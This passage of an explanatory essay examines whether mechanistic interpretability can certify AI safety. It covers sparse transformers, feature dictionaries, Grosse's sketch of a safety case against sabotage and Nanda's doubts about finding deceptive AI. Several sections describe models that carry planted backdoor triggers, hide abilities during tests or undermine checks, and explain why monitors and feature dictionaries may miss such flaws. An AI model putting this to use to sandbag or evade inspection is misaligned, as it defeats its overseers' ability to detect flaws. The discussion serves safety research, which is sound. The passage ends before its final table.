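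That region has to stay small for the circuit to be much simpler than the network. When Hadad and colleagues let each pixel vary five times as much, the average proved circuit for handwritten digits grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons. Doubling the range for the taxiing network left 7.9 of its 8 filters in the circuit. The proofs are also slow, taking about 10 minutes per circuit for the digit network, which has 10,479 weights, and about 50 minutes for the network that classifies photographs. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to reach larger models as verifiers improve, but today's verifiers cannot handle the most advanced models.

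## Are neural networks the kind of system that can be taken apart?

The second step of the interpretability reply is that a trained network has parts people can identify. This holds for the modular addition network, but that network performs one simple task, and large models may be different. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that researchers should stop looking for clockwork-like mechanisms inside them. It also argues that nobody has shown that AI models reason by processes a person could follow.

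Defenders of the field partly agree. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the term "Explanatory Optimism" for the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks handle new cases. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this conjecture is true.

### Strong and weak links

Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a complex system as a huge number of components with many weak connections between them. The system's behaviour emerges only when enough components interact, so studying them one at a time reveals little. Meteorologists, for example, do not track every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons.

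Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, defined complexity in much the same way but was more hopeful about understanding it. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), he observed that many complex systems consist of parts within parts, such as organs made of tissues made of cells. He called a system nearly decomposable if the links within each part are strong and the links between parts are weak, though not negligible.

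Simon's example is a building with good insulation between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose it has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Every hour, the temperature T of cubicle i changes by

Σ rᵢⱼ(Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

where the sum runs over the other three cubicles j. Let r be 0.4 for two cubicles in the same room and 0.005 for two in different rooms.

| Hours | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
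|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| 100 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| 200 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 19.9 | 19.9 |

Each room settles at a single temperature within three hours, almost independently of the other. The two rooms then take more than a week to reach the same temperature, and one thermometer per room is enough to predict how their temperatures change during that time. Swapping the starting temperatures of A1 and A2 would not affect room B, which responds only to room A's average.

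This property greatly shortens the description of a large system. A thousand components form 499,500 pairs. If they fall into 100 groups of ten, and the groups affect each other only through averages, a description needs to cover just 4,500 pairs of components within groups and 4,950 pairs of groups.

But weak links can add up. Suppose a component has nine links of strength 1 within its group and 990 links of strength 0.01 to components outside it. If the outside influences push in random directions, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.3. If they all push the same way, their total is 9.9, which is more than the 9 that the component's own group can contribute. A network might therefore be nearly decomposable on ordinary inputs but not on a rare input that aligns the weak influences, whether by chance or by an attacker's design.

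Simon expected complex systems to have separate parts because systems with such parts form faster. He imagined two watchmakers making watches of a thousand parts each. One builds stable units of ten parts and combines them, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted. If each has a 1 percent chance of being interrupted while adding any part, the second takes about four thousand times as long to finish a watch.

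Training gives less reason to expect a network to have separate parts, because it adjusts all the weights slightly at every step and no interruption destroys a half-built mechanism. Simon also acknowledged that some important systems may lack this structure, and thought they might largely escape our understanding.

### Redundancy, heuristics and shared mechanisms

Evidence from trained networks is mixed. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often behave much the same overall after researchers remove whole layers. They conclude that individual components reveal far less than how those components are organised. The backup heads described earlier support the same conclusion on a smaller scale.

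A redundant system can still have distinct parts. A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, and engineers understand both. Transformers tolerate missing layers partly because each layer adds its results to a token's activations instead of replacing them, so later layers still receive what the earlier ones computed.

Redundancy makes the parts harder to find by ablation, because researchers don't know in advance which components can replace each other. The roughly 5,200 attention heads and MLPs in Chinchilla form 13.5 million pairs and 23 billion groups of three. A developer could not test all of these, so a certifier would need some other evidence that the search had found every backup.

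Networks may also solve a task with several partial rules instead of one algorithm, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics", though they cite evidence that others learn genuine algorithms. A heuristic is still a part that researchers can study, but an explanation made of hundreds of them would be long, and a certifier would also have to know which ones determine the output when they conflict.

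If different networks develop the same mechanisms, researchers can apply what they learn about one network to others. Networks that learn modular addition only sometimes develop the same mechanisms. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) think it plausible that transformers of all sizes share recurring circuits, but call their evidence preliminary. It includes a finding that mostly the same tokens are easy or hard to predict for two very different kinds of transformer.

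Some networks may also be simpler than they look. An article on Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, discusses "interference weights", which arise because features have to share a limited number of dimensions. These weights can imply a strong link between two features that never interact on real data. If researchers could identify and remove these links, a much sparser network might remain. A certifier would have to be careful, because a link that does nothing on ordinary data might still matter on an unusual input.

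Individual neurons may also be more useful units of analysis than researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoder features do.

### Complete access to the system

Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare AI models to people, who know more than they can explain. A driver who picks one parking space over the next often cannot say why, because many small influences went into the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if people cannot explain their own thinking, it seems ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of a similarly complex model.

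The comparison is weak because the driver has only introspection to go on, while researchers can examine a network directly. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, they can observe everything inside it exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly, and change any value as precisely as they like. Meteorologists cannot rerun a day's weather with one condition changed. A network's decision could still result from thousands of small influences, in which case even a perfect account of it would be a very long list.

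Complete access to a system is not enough by itself to understand it. The neuroscientists Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by studying a computer chip as if it were a brain. They used an exact simulation of a 1970s processor with 3,510 transistors and recorded the activity of every transistor while the chip started up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

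They then removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were necessary for some games but not others. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that many programs use, so a researcher who concluded that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be badly wrong.

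Other standard methods also gave results that looked meaningful. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although the five that Jonas and Kording presented had no direct connection with brightness. When they reduced the whole chip's activity to six signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Yet these results fell far short of what an engineering student learns about the chip, which is that it fetches an instruction, decodes it, performs the operation and stores the result.

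Engineers completely understand the chip, which consists of modules inside modules. The methods failed even on this system, which people can take apart, so the failure of similar methods on neural networks, which Hendrycks and Hiscott describe at length, is weak evidence that networks cannot be taken apart. The study is also a reason to be cautious about ablation, since a component can be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it.

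Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers can do something similar by choosing prompts that differ in one respect, as in activation patching. Their task is easier than studying the chip through video games, provided they can isolate the behaviour they care about in this way.

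### Can an explanation be short enough?

The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce such a model's behaviour to a paragraph. They argue that if this were possible, the model could probably have been far smaller. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

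Lillicrap and Kording (2019) developed this argument in more detail in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They think people can meaningfully understand a system only if it has a compact description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go. However many rules a player learns, there is still a lot left to learn about how to play better.

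Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with broad abilities to be even harder to compress than those that play Go, because much of what they know consists of arbitrary facts about the world. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often carry them, and that a famous song describes red ones, and no general principle implies any of these facts. At the time, when researchers compressed networks that recognise everyday objects, they could not easily get below about 100,000 weights, and even the compressed versions made no sense to a person.

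However, the size of a network is not a good measure of its complexity. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes an artificial network of 5,000 units whose activity stays within six dimensions because of how the units are connected. That network is linear and therefore far simpler than a language model, but it shows that thousands of units do not have to behave in thousands of independent ways.

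A description can also become much shorter once someone finds the right way to express it. Simon called this "recoding". Reordering the numbers, for example, greatly shortened the description of the network that multiplies modulo a prime.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a general reason to expect that a network can be compressed to some extent. A network can handle new cases only if it has picked up regularities in its training data, and those regularities make a shorter description possible. But they concede that a compressed file is not necessarily easier to understand than the original. Their argument therefore gives more support to the claim that a shorter description exists than to the claim that people could understand it.

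A certifier may not need to follow the whole explanation of a model. Hendrycks and Hiscott are surely right that a paragraph is too short, but an explanation of a terabyte model could fill a gigabyte and still be a thousand times smaller than the model. Nobody has produced a compact, formal explanation of a large model, but if one existed, a program could check it, and the certifier would have to understand only the program and the claim it had checked.

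Facts such as those about balloons can also stay unexplained if they don't affect the safety claim. Leaving facts unexplained works best for narrow claims, such as the claim that a runway detector ignores hangars. It is less clear whether this works for claims about honesty, because whether a statement misleads someone depends on what is true and what that person already believes, which could involve almost anything the model knows.

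### The loss of edge cases

Compression raises a more serious problem for safety. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer. An explanation that keeps only the main features will leave out these cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The account of Chinchilla's letter heads had this weakness.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying that people can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision". A rough explanation may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model roughly, but a guarantee for a safety-critical system needs a very precise one. An explanation that is good science can therefore still be too imprecise to give a certifier good evidence.

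A short explanation can still cover edge cases if it describes a mechanism instead of summarising typical behaviour. ARC's account of its ten-weight network identified exactly which pairs of numbers the network gets wrong. Gao and colleagues found a similar example in a language model they had trained to be easier to take apart.

### Training networks to come apart

If ordinary training produces tangled networks, developers could change the training. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, and in the sparsest models only about one in a thousand remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the network has less room to spread a concept over many neurons.

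Researchers tested sparse models on 20 simple tasks that required choosing between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when they held the rest of the network at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

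One task was to close quoted text in Python, which allows single or double quotation marks but requires the closing mark to match the opening one. One neuron in the first layer detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network and the circuit uses nine of them, so even this very clear mechanism shares its parts with other behaviour.

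Another task was to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and uses a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues realised from this mechanism that a very long list would dilute the average, and correctly predicted that the model would then write one bracket where it needed two. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models use a similar method.

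Gao and colleagues needed about a day of work to interpret each of the three circuits they studied by hand, which they had chosen because they looked simple. In the bracket circuit, six components had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced it without examples of the task. They also note that freezing the rest of the network at its average activity is an imperfect test of faithfulness. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 forum post, reports a replication of their main results and gives four lines of evidence that the search for small circuits produces unfaithful ones. A circuit may be easy to read because the search has removed some of what the model does.

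In a follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether individual weights in sparse models make sense across all kinds of text, not just in one task. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short program to describe those places. To test the description, the researchers restored the weight only in the places the program identified. A description passed if this recovered at least 75 percent of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25 percent.

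| Model | Weights that passed on the original text | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text (Pythia) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The figures leave out weights that are exactly zero. Sparse training clearly helped, and about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed reliably. But most of the remaining weights in these models have no short description that stays accurate on new text. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

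Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They think such models are unlikely to match the most advanced ones. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes this as a challenge. In a comment on leogao's 2025 forum post announcing the work, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than a handful of components.

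Gao and colleagues suggest two ways to use sparse models without replacing the dense ones. One is to build a series of sparse models, up to the level of GPT-3, and look for circuits that also occur in larger models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. A test on a different task had a weaker effect.

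One proposal is to train bridged models on narrow but important subjects, such as deception or refusal, for use in safety cases. This would take much less work than explaining a whole model. But the certifier would receive an explanation of the sparse model and would need separate evidence that the dense model works the same way. Training on a narrow subject could also miss a mechanism that becomes active only outside that subject.

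### Working from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside networks, but to start from higher-level patterns, as meteorologists and biologists do. They prefer representation engineering, in which researchers study patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthen or suppress them, much like the probes and steering described earlier. They say researchers have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack, to remove dangerous knowledge and to edit a model's values. Engineers would set a safety objective, then use these patterns to measure and adjust the model's compliance without first having to explain its circuits.

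Representation engineering already works on large models and could give a certifier useful measurements. Suppose a monitor for deception makes no errors on 10,000 independent test cases. By the 3/n rule, its error rate on similar cases is probably below 0.03 percent. The result does not show how the monitor would perform in new conditions or after retraining, or whether the model could deceive someone without producing the pattern the monitor detects. The certifier therefore still faces most of the problems of ordinary testing.

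The comparison with the weather also depends on small details averaging out. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because molecules affect the weather only in aggregate, the same property that makes Simon's building easy to describe. Lillicrap and Kording point out that a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, can describe a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. But each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of everything since birth, and the units of a trained network also differ from one another. If small details do not average out, they are a problem for the top-down approach as well as for reverse engineering.

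Lillicrap and Kording advise studying how a network learns, since the training code is short and people already understand it. EASA's learning assurance similarly concentrates on the data and the training process. Knowing how a network learns helps engineers build and improve networks, but it does not show what a particular network has learned.

Representation engineering can show that a network represents a given concept and that the concept influences its behaviour. But somebody has to choose the concept first, so the method is poorly suited to finding a mechanism nobody has thought to look for. A hidden trigger can be such a mechanism, because it is a small detail that may have no visible effect on a model's overall patterns until someone uses it.

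## Could inspection show that a dangerous mechanism is absent?

The fourth step of the interpretability reply is that an account of a network can support a safety claim, for example that the network contains no hidden trigger. It is much harder to show that a trigger is absent than that one is present. If researchers find a trigger in the runway detector and show that it changes the output, they have established that it exists, whatever the rest of the network does. But a search that finds no trigger may have missed one.

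Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, writes that safety requires claims such as "a model will never lie". Such a claim covers the worst case, including inputs unlike any in training, whereas machine learning researchers usually measure average performance over a range of inputs. Olah adds that perhaps only "deliberate" failures matter, though he finds it very unclear how to define them.

### Listing every feature

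Elhage and colleagues suggested a way to support claims that a dangerous mechanism is absent, known as enumerative safety, in their 2022 work on superposition. If researchers could list every feature in a network, they could test a claim about everything the network might do by checking the features one by one, a long but finite task. Olah describes a complete set of features as "a hook to enumerate over", and calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

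With superposition, nobody knows how many features a layer holds, so researchers cannot tell when their list of features is complete. The list would be easy to make if each neuron stood for one feature.

Even a complete list of a model's features would not show that a dangerous mechanism is absent. A model needs some way to represent lying to write a crime novel, so a deception feature is not a sign that the model is dishonest. Elhage and colleagues therefore propose subtler claims, such as that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. To establish this, researchers have to check the connections between features as well as the features themselves. If a dictionary has 12 million features in use, one person spending a minute on each and working 2,000 hours a year would need a century to look at them all. Those features also form 72 trillion pairs that could be connected.

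*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that a catalogue of features describes a network completely only if everything the network computes passes through directions that each have a meaning people can understand. There is good evidence that networks represent many things this way, but much less evidence that they represent everything this way. For instance, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter that matches nothing in the program's input or output. If a network had such a feature, researchers who studied only the texts that activate it would struggle to say what it was for.

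Some of a network's knowledge may not be represented by any feature. A chess program can move its knights correctly without storing the rule for knight moves anywhere, if many small mechanisms together produce legal moves. Similarly, a network could tend to deceive people in certain situations without having a feature that represents deception.

A longer list of features does not necessarily bring researchers closer to a complete one. The essay gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes separately, using six features. A large enough dictionary might instead have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, and would describe the model less well.

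### How rare a concept can be

Even when a concept has its own direction, a dictionary may miss it. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. The model could name every London borough when asked, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of them.

The researchers then looked for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each word appeared in text like that used to train the dictionaries. Common concepts nearly always had a feature and rare ones usually did not. A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature if it appeared slightly less than once in every N tokens, where N is the number of the dictionary's features that were ever active. The largest dictionary had about 12 million such features. By this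 rule, a dictionary would need about a billion active features to have an even chance of including one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

Suppose somebody plants a trigger phrase in 1,000 places in ten trillion tokens of training text. The phrase then makes up one token in ten billion. To have a 50% chance of including it, a dictionary would need about ten billion active features, about 800 times as many as the largest one had. This estimate relies on a pattern seen in everyday concepts and may not hold for triggers, but it suggests that the features a certifier most needs are among the hardest to find.

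A dictionary can represent a concept without having a separate feature for it. For example, a dictionary without a feature for New York City could still represent it by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with another for places in New York State. But an inspector would have to know which combination to look for.

### A safety case based on features

In November 2024 Roger Grosse, in a post for Anthropic, sketched how a developer might use a feature dictionary without claiming that it was complete. The sketch is part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Grosse imagines a model so capable that its developer cannot rule out sabotage. Such a model might slip weaknesses into software, hide its abilities or motives until after testing, or undermine the checks that it helps to run. The developer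 would proceed as follows:

1. Train a feature dictionary on every layer of the model.
2. List concepts related to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans, and look for matching features. A weaker model, which has not shown a capacity for sabotage, describes all the features and selects candidates. Staff also instruct or steer the main model to misbehave and note which features become active.
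3. Examine the candidates by hand and grade them. Deception is of moderate concern, because a single instance usually does little harm. Intent to carry out a harmful plan is of high concern.
4. Monitor these features whenever the model is in use. The system points out features of moderate concern to the user, while one of high concern ends the session. If high-concern features activate more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.
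5. Check whether the model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching. Staff steer features related to truth so that the model believes either that it is in a test or that it is in unmonitored use. If it performs better when it feels unobserved, it has probably been holding back in tests.
6. Validate the whole procedure on model organisms, which are networks deliberately trained to have a known flaw.

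For the last step, the developer would use three model organisms that represent the most plausible kinds of malign AI. Features of concern should activate every time one of them misbehaves and stay inactive in harmless situations. Switching those features off should stop the misbehaviour, which would show that they help to cause it. One team would then try to build flawed models that escape detection by a second team. The first team would know the procedure but not which features it monitors, and would have to explain how each flaw could plausibly arise in training.

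Since a model's internals might come to mislead inspectors, the developer also never uses the features in training.

Grosse's sketch needs only the claim that seriously harmful reasoning always activates a feature of high concern. It does not assume that features are the units in which the model computes, so it avoids some of the objections to a complete catalogue. However, model organisms can supply only examples, which cannot establish that the claim holds in every case.

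The post presents the experiments and their results as hypothetical and optimistic. It gives no figure for the remaining risk, although Grosse says a safety case should ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe. He thinks none of the post's sketches fully succeeds.

### Where the sketch could fail

Missing features are an obvious weakness, and Grosse proposes an experiment to deal with them. The developer measures how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in a specific context. Call this number b. The developer also measures how many times a dictionary has to encounter a feature in order to learn it, which we can call r. If the dictionary trains on a share s of the model's original training data, it will encounter the backdoor about s × b times, so it needs

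s ≥ r ÷ b

If b is 1,000 and r is 100, the dictionary must train on at least a tenth of the data. Grosse expects a deliberate backdoor to need fewer examples than a flaw that arises naturally, so a dictionary that can detect the backdoor should also detect natural flaws. But if b is 50 and r is 100, even the full dataset is not enough. Grosse accepts that the experiment might show this, or show that the dictionary needs an impractical number of examples or features.

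The monitor could also react to harmless text. A feature for harmful intent may well activate when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, and this may be hard to distinguish from a real plan. If such a feature activated by mistake in one conversation in a million, a model with ten million conversations a day would trigger ten false alarms daily, and the developer would have to withdraw the model almost at once. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but might miss real plans.

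Goldowsky-Dill, another interpretability researcher, asked how the developer would find high-concern features. These features must almost never activate in normal use, or the model would be withdrawn, but a dictionary generally learns only features that activate on some of its data. The developer would need other sources, such as the model before safety training, transcripts of harmful behaviour, or a model that staff have steered to behave badly. Instructing the model to do something catastrophic would probably not be enough, because a well-trained model should refuse.

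Features of moderate concern are easier to find. A model may lie harmlessly when it plays a dishonest car salesman, and the same feature might activate when the model assures a user that sabotaged code is safe. The developer has to hope that a feature learned in one setting works in another. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could collect enough evidence to make this likely, but would struggle to be highly confident. Grosse agreed that finding such features is an open problem. He suggested that a rule might work better than a single feature. For instance, the rule could raise an alarm when a feature for harmful intent is active and features for fictional characters are not. Each such exception would prevent some false alarms, but might also cause the rule to miss a real case.

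Further training can also change what a feature's direction represents. Grosse worries that representations could change even during a single long task, until the model can reason strategically in a way that the dictionary no longer captures. In the test for hidden motives, steering may produce activations so unusual that the model detects that something is wrong or behaves abnormally for some other reason.

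The developer's confidence rests on the model organisms, and real flaws may work differently from the ones that researchers plant. Even if the organisms are realistic, there are only three, and a method that missed 63 percent of such flaws would still have a 5 percent chance of catching all three. The contest between attackers and defenders adds more cases, but good model organisms are hard to make, and after many rounds the defenders may have learned to catch only the kinds of flaw that the attackers build. Someone also has to decide what counts as winning, for example whether it is good enough if the defenders lose one round, improve their method and then win every later round.

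Another difficulty is that the developer keeps only features that match a prepared list of human concepts. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues that feature dictionaries are powerful tools for finding concepts nobody knew to look for, but may be less effective than other methods for acting on known ones. The developer therefore gives up much of the dictionaries' advantage. Grosse notes that probes, which are trained to recognise chosen concepts directly, could support a broadly similar safety case.

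### What a clean result is worth

Suppose 10 percent of models of some type have a hidden flaw. An inspection catches 80 percent of the flawed models and raises a false alarm for 5 percent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are flawed and 900 are sound. The inspection passes 20 of the flawed models and 855 of the sound ones, so the chance that a model with a clean result is flawed is

20 ÷ (20 + 855) = 2.3%

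The inspection has reduced the risk to less than a quarter of what it was, but 2.3 percent is far above any limit that an aviation or nuclear regulator would accept. In general, if p is the share of models with a flaw, m the share of flaws that the inspection misses and a the false alarm rate, the risk after a clean result is

pm ÷ (pm + (1 − p)(1 − a))

Bringing this down to one in a million with the same p and a would require an inspection that misses no more than about one flaw in 117,000. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that miss rate would mean testing the inspection on about 350,000 flawed models and catching every one. The table gives figures for less demanding targets.

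| Risk after a clean result | Highest acceptable miss rate | Flawed models it must catch without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 12 | 35 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 117 | 350 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,170 | 3,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 117,000 | 350,000 |

A laboratory might build 35 model organisms, or perhaps 350 if it could automate the work. It is hard to see how anyone could build 350,000 that were both realistic and distinct. Inspection thus faces the same obstacle as ordinary testing, except that each trial requires building a flawed model.

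Even eliminating false alarms would barely help, since the risk after a clean result in the original example would still be 2.2 percent. Better evidence from other sources would help much more. If the developer already had good reason to think that only one model in 1,000 was flawed, the inspection could miss one flaw in about 1,050 and still bring the risk down to one in a million. Demonstrating that miss rate would take about 3,200 model organisms. In that case, most of the confidence would come from what the developer knew beforehand, as in Littlewood and Strigini's analysis of software testing.

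Combining several mediocre inspections may be easier, but it works well only if they miss flaws largely independently of each other. With full independence, each clean result multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21. Eight clean results would then bring the risk below one in a million, although 34 percent of sound models would fail at least one inspection. But if one flaw in 50 is invisible to every method, perhaps because all of them rely on the same dictionary, eight clean results would leave a risk of about 1 in 300, and further inspections of the same kind would not reduce it. Butler and Finelli found the same problem with separately written programs.

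### Nanda's argument and the case for a fallible check

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. The argument is that a deceptive model can say whatever its developers want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei expressed a similar hope about jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Developers can now find these only by trying them, but if they could look inside a model, they might be able to block all of them systematically.

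In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), Nanda says he thinks current lines of research will not produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability. He suggests a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough definition of high reliability. He calls the usual case for interpretability an "isolated demand for rigor", because those who make it recognise the serious flaws in behavioural tests but assume that interpretability has none as serious. Superposition and the errors of existing tools already prevent very confident conclusions, even if a model does nothing to hide its reasoning.

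Nanda writes that researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis, but that rigorously proving a model has no deception circuits seems incredibly hard. He asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" He also asks whether researchers would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of the model.

A reader replied in the comments that someone who understood 99.9 percent of a model could run that part alone and leave out whatever was hidden in the remaining 0.1 percent. This resembles Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace a network with code extracted from it. Another reader agreed in principle, but doubted that any existing explanation accounts for more than 20 to 50 percent of even the small part of a model that it covers. Another objection was that an apparently complete reconstruction can carry information that nobody understands, for example in the exact strengths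 of its features.

Other readers thought less evidence might be enough. One argued that developers don't need to list every feature, only to know whether a model's level of deception is low and falling or high and rising from one generation to the next. That would be much easier to measure, but it assumes that the kinds of deception researchers can measure rise and fall with the kinds they can't. Another reader pointed to probes that had detected strategic deception with 95 to 99 percent accuracy. Nanda answered that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99 percent confidence in unfamiliar conditions on new generations of models. In the example above, a clean result from an inspection that caught 99 percent of flaws would leave a risk of about 1 in 860.

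Nanda is less sure of his long-term forecast than the title of his post suggests. He says that a new way of training or interpreting models could change the outlook, and that he cannot predict what large numbers of advanced AI systems working on the problem might achieve. His argument is strongest against using current methods to certify that a dangerous mechanism is absent, and the arithmetic of clean results supports it. But it does not rule out proving a narrower claim about a smaller system. It also applies beyond interpretability, since Nanda is just as doubtful that behavioural tests can be highly reliable.

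Nanda also still favours inspection as one of several defences, because it may fail for different reasons from the others. Even if a model recognises a test and behaves well, its activations might reveal a difference between its output and what it represents internally. According to a summary by Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, Nanda thinks inspection should help to detect 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time, if other techniques fill the gaps. For a dangerous plan that depended on a single concept, this would mean a detection rate of 81 percent, close to the rate in the example.

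Such an inspection would catch 80 of the 100 flawed models in every 1,000 and raise 45 false alarms. Nearly two-thirds of its alarms would be genuine, so an alarm would be ample reason to delay a release and investigate. That alone could justify the expense for a developer, even though a clean result would leave far too much risk for a certifier to conclude that the danger was absent.

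## Can an explanation be turned into a mathematical proof?

A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has thought to test. If researchers could turn an explanation of a network into a proof about its behaviour, a certifier would not need thousands of flawed models to measure how often inspections miss flaws. This would also establish the strongest form of the fourth step of the interpretability reply, that an explanation of a network can support a safety claim.

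### A guarantee calculated from the weights

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a way to do this for very small networks. Each of their theorems has the form

E[f(y, M(x))] ≥ b

Here M is the network, x is an input and y is the correct answer. The function f scores the network's answer, and E is the average score over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is the network's accuracy, and the theorem guarantees an accuracy of at least b.

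The proof consists of a program that calculates b from the weights, and a mathematical argument that the program never returns more than the true average for any weights. Somebody has to check the argument once. After that, running the program on a particular network completes the proof for that network. The number of operations the program performs is a good measure of the proof's length.

The explanation of the network determines which shortcuts the program can take. If the explanation is wrong, the theorem is still true, but b is too low for the guarantee to be useful. A certifier therefore doesn't have to trust the explanation or the company that supplied it.

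Understanding a network shortens proofs about it by reducing the number of cases to check. Suppose a network's score depends on two inputs that can each take 64 values. Someone who knows nothing else has to try all 4,096 pairs to find the lowest score. If they know the score is the sum of two parts, each depending on only one input, 128 calculations are enough, because the lowest total is the sum of the two lowest parts.

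No explanation covers everything, so the proof must also account for the parts the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues assume that these parts take whatever values would hurt the network's performance most. Setting them to zero or to their average, as in an ordinary ablation, isn't enough, because the real values may do more harm on some inputs. The worst-case assumption keeps the theorem true, but the guaranteed performance can be much lower than the network's actual performance.

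### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested their method on a one-layer transformer with a single attention head and no MLPs. The model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check them all. The researchers trained 151 copies, each from a different random start.

The trained networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. For the list 10, 20, 22, 23, the networks give 76 percent of their attention to 23, 22 percent to 22, 2 percent to 20 and almost none to 10, so the output favours 23. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, and all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01 percent of lists.

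The researchers wrote 102 proofs that use this explanation to varying degrees. The table shows some of them, with averages over the 151 networks.

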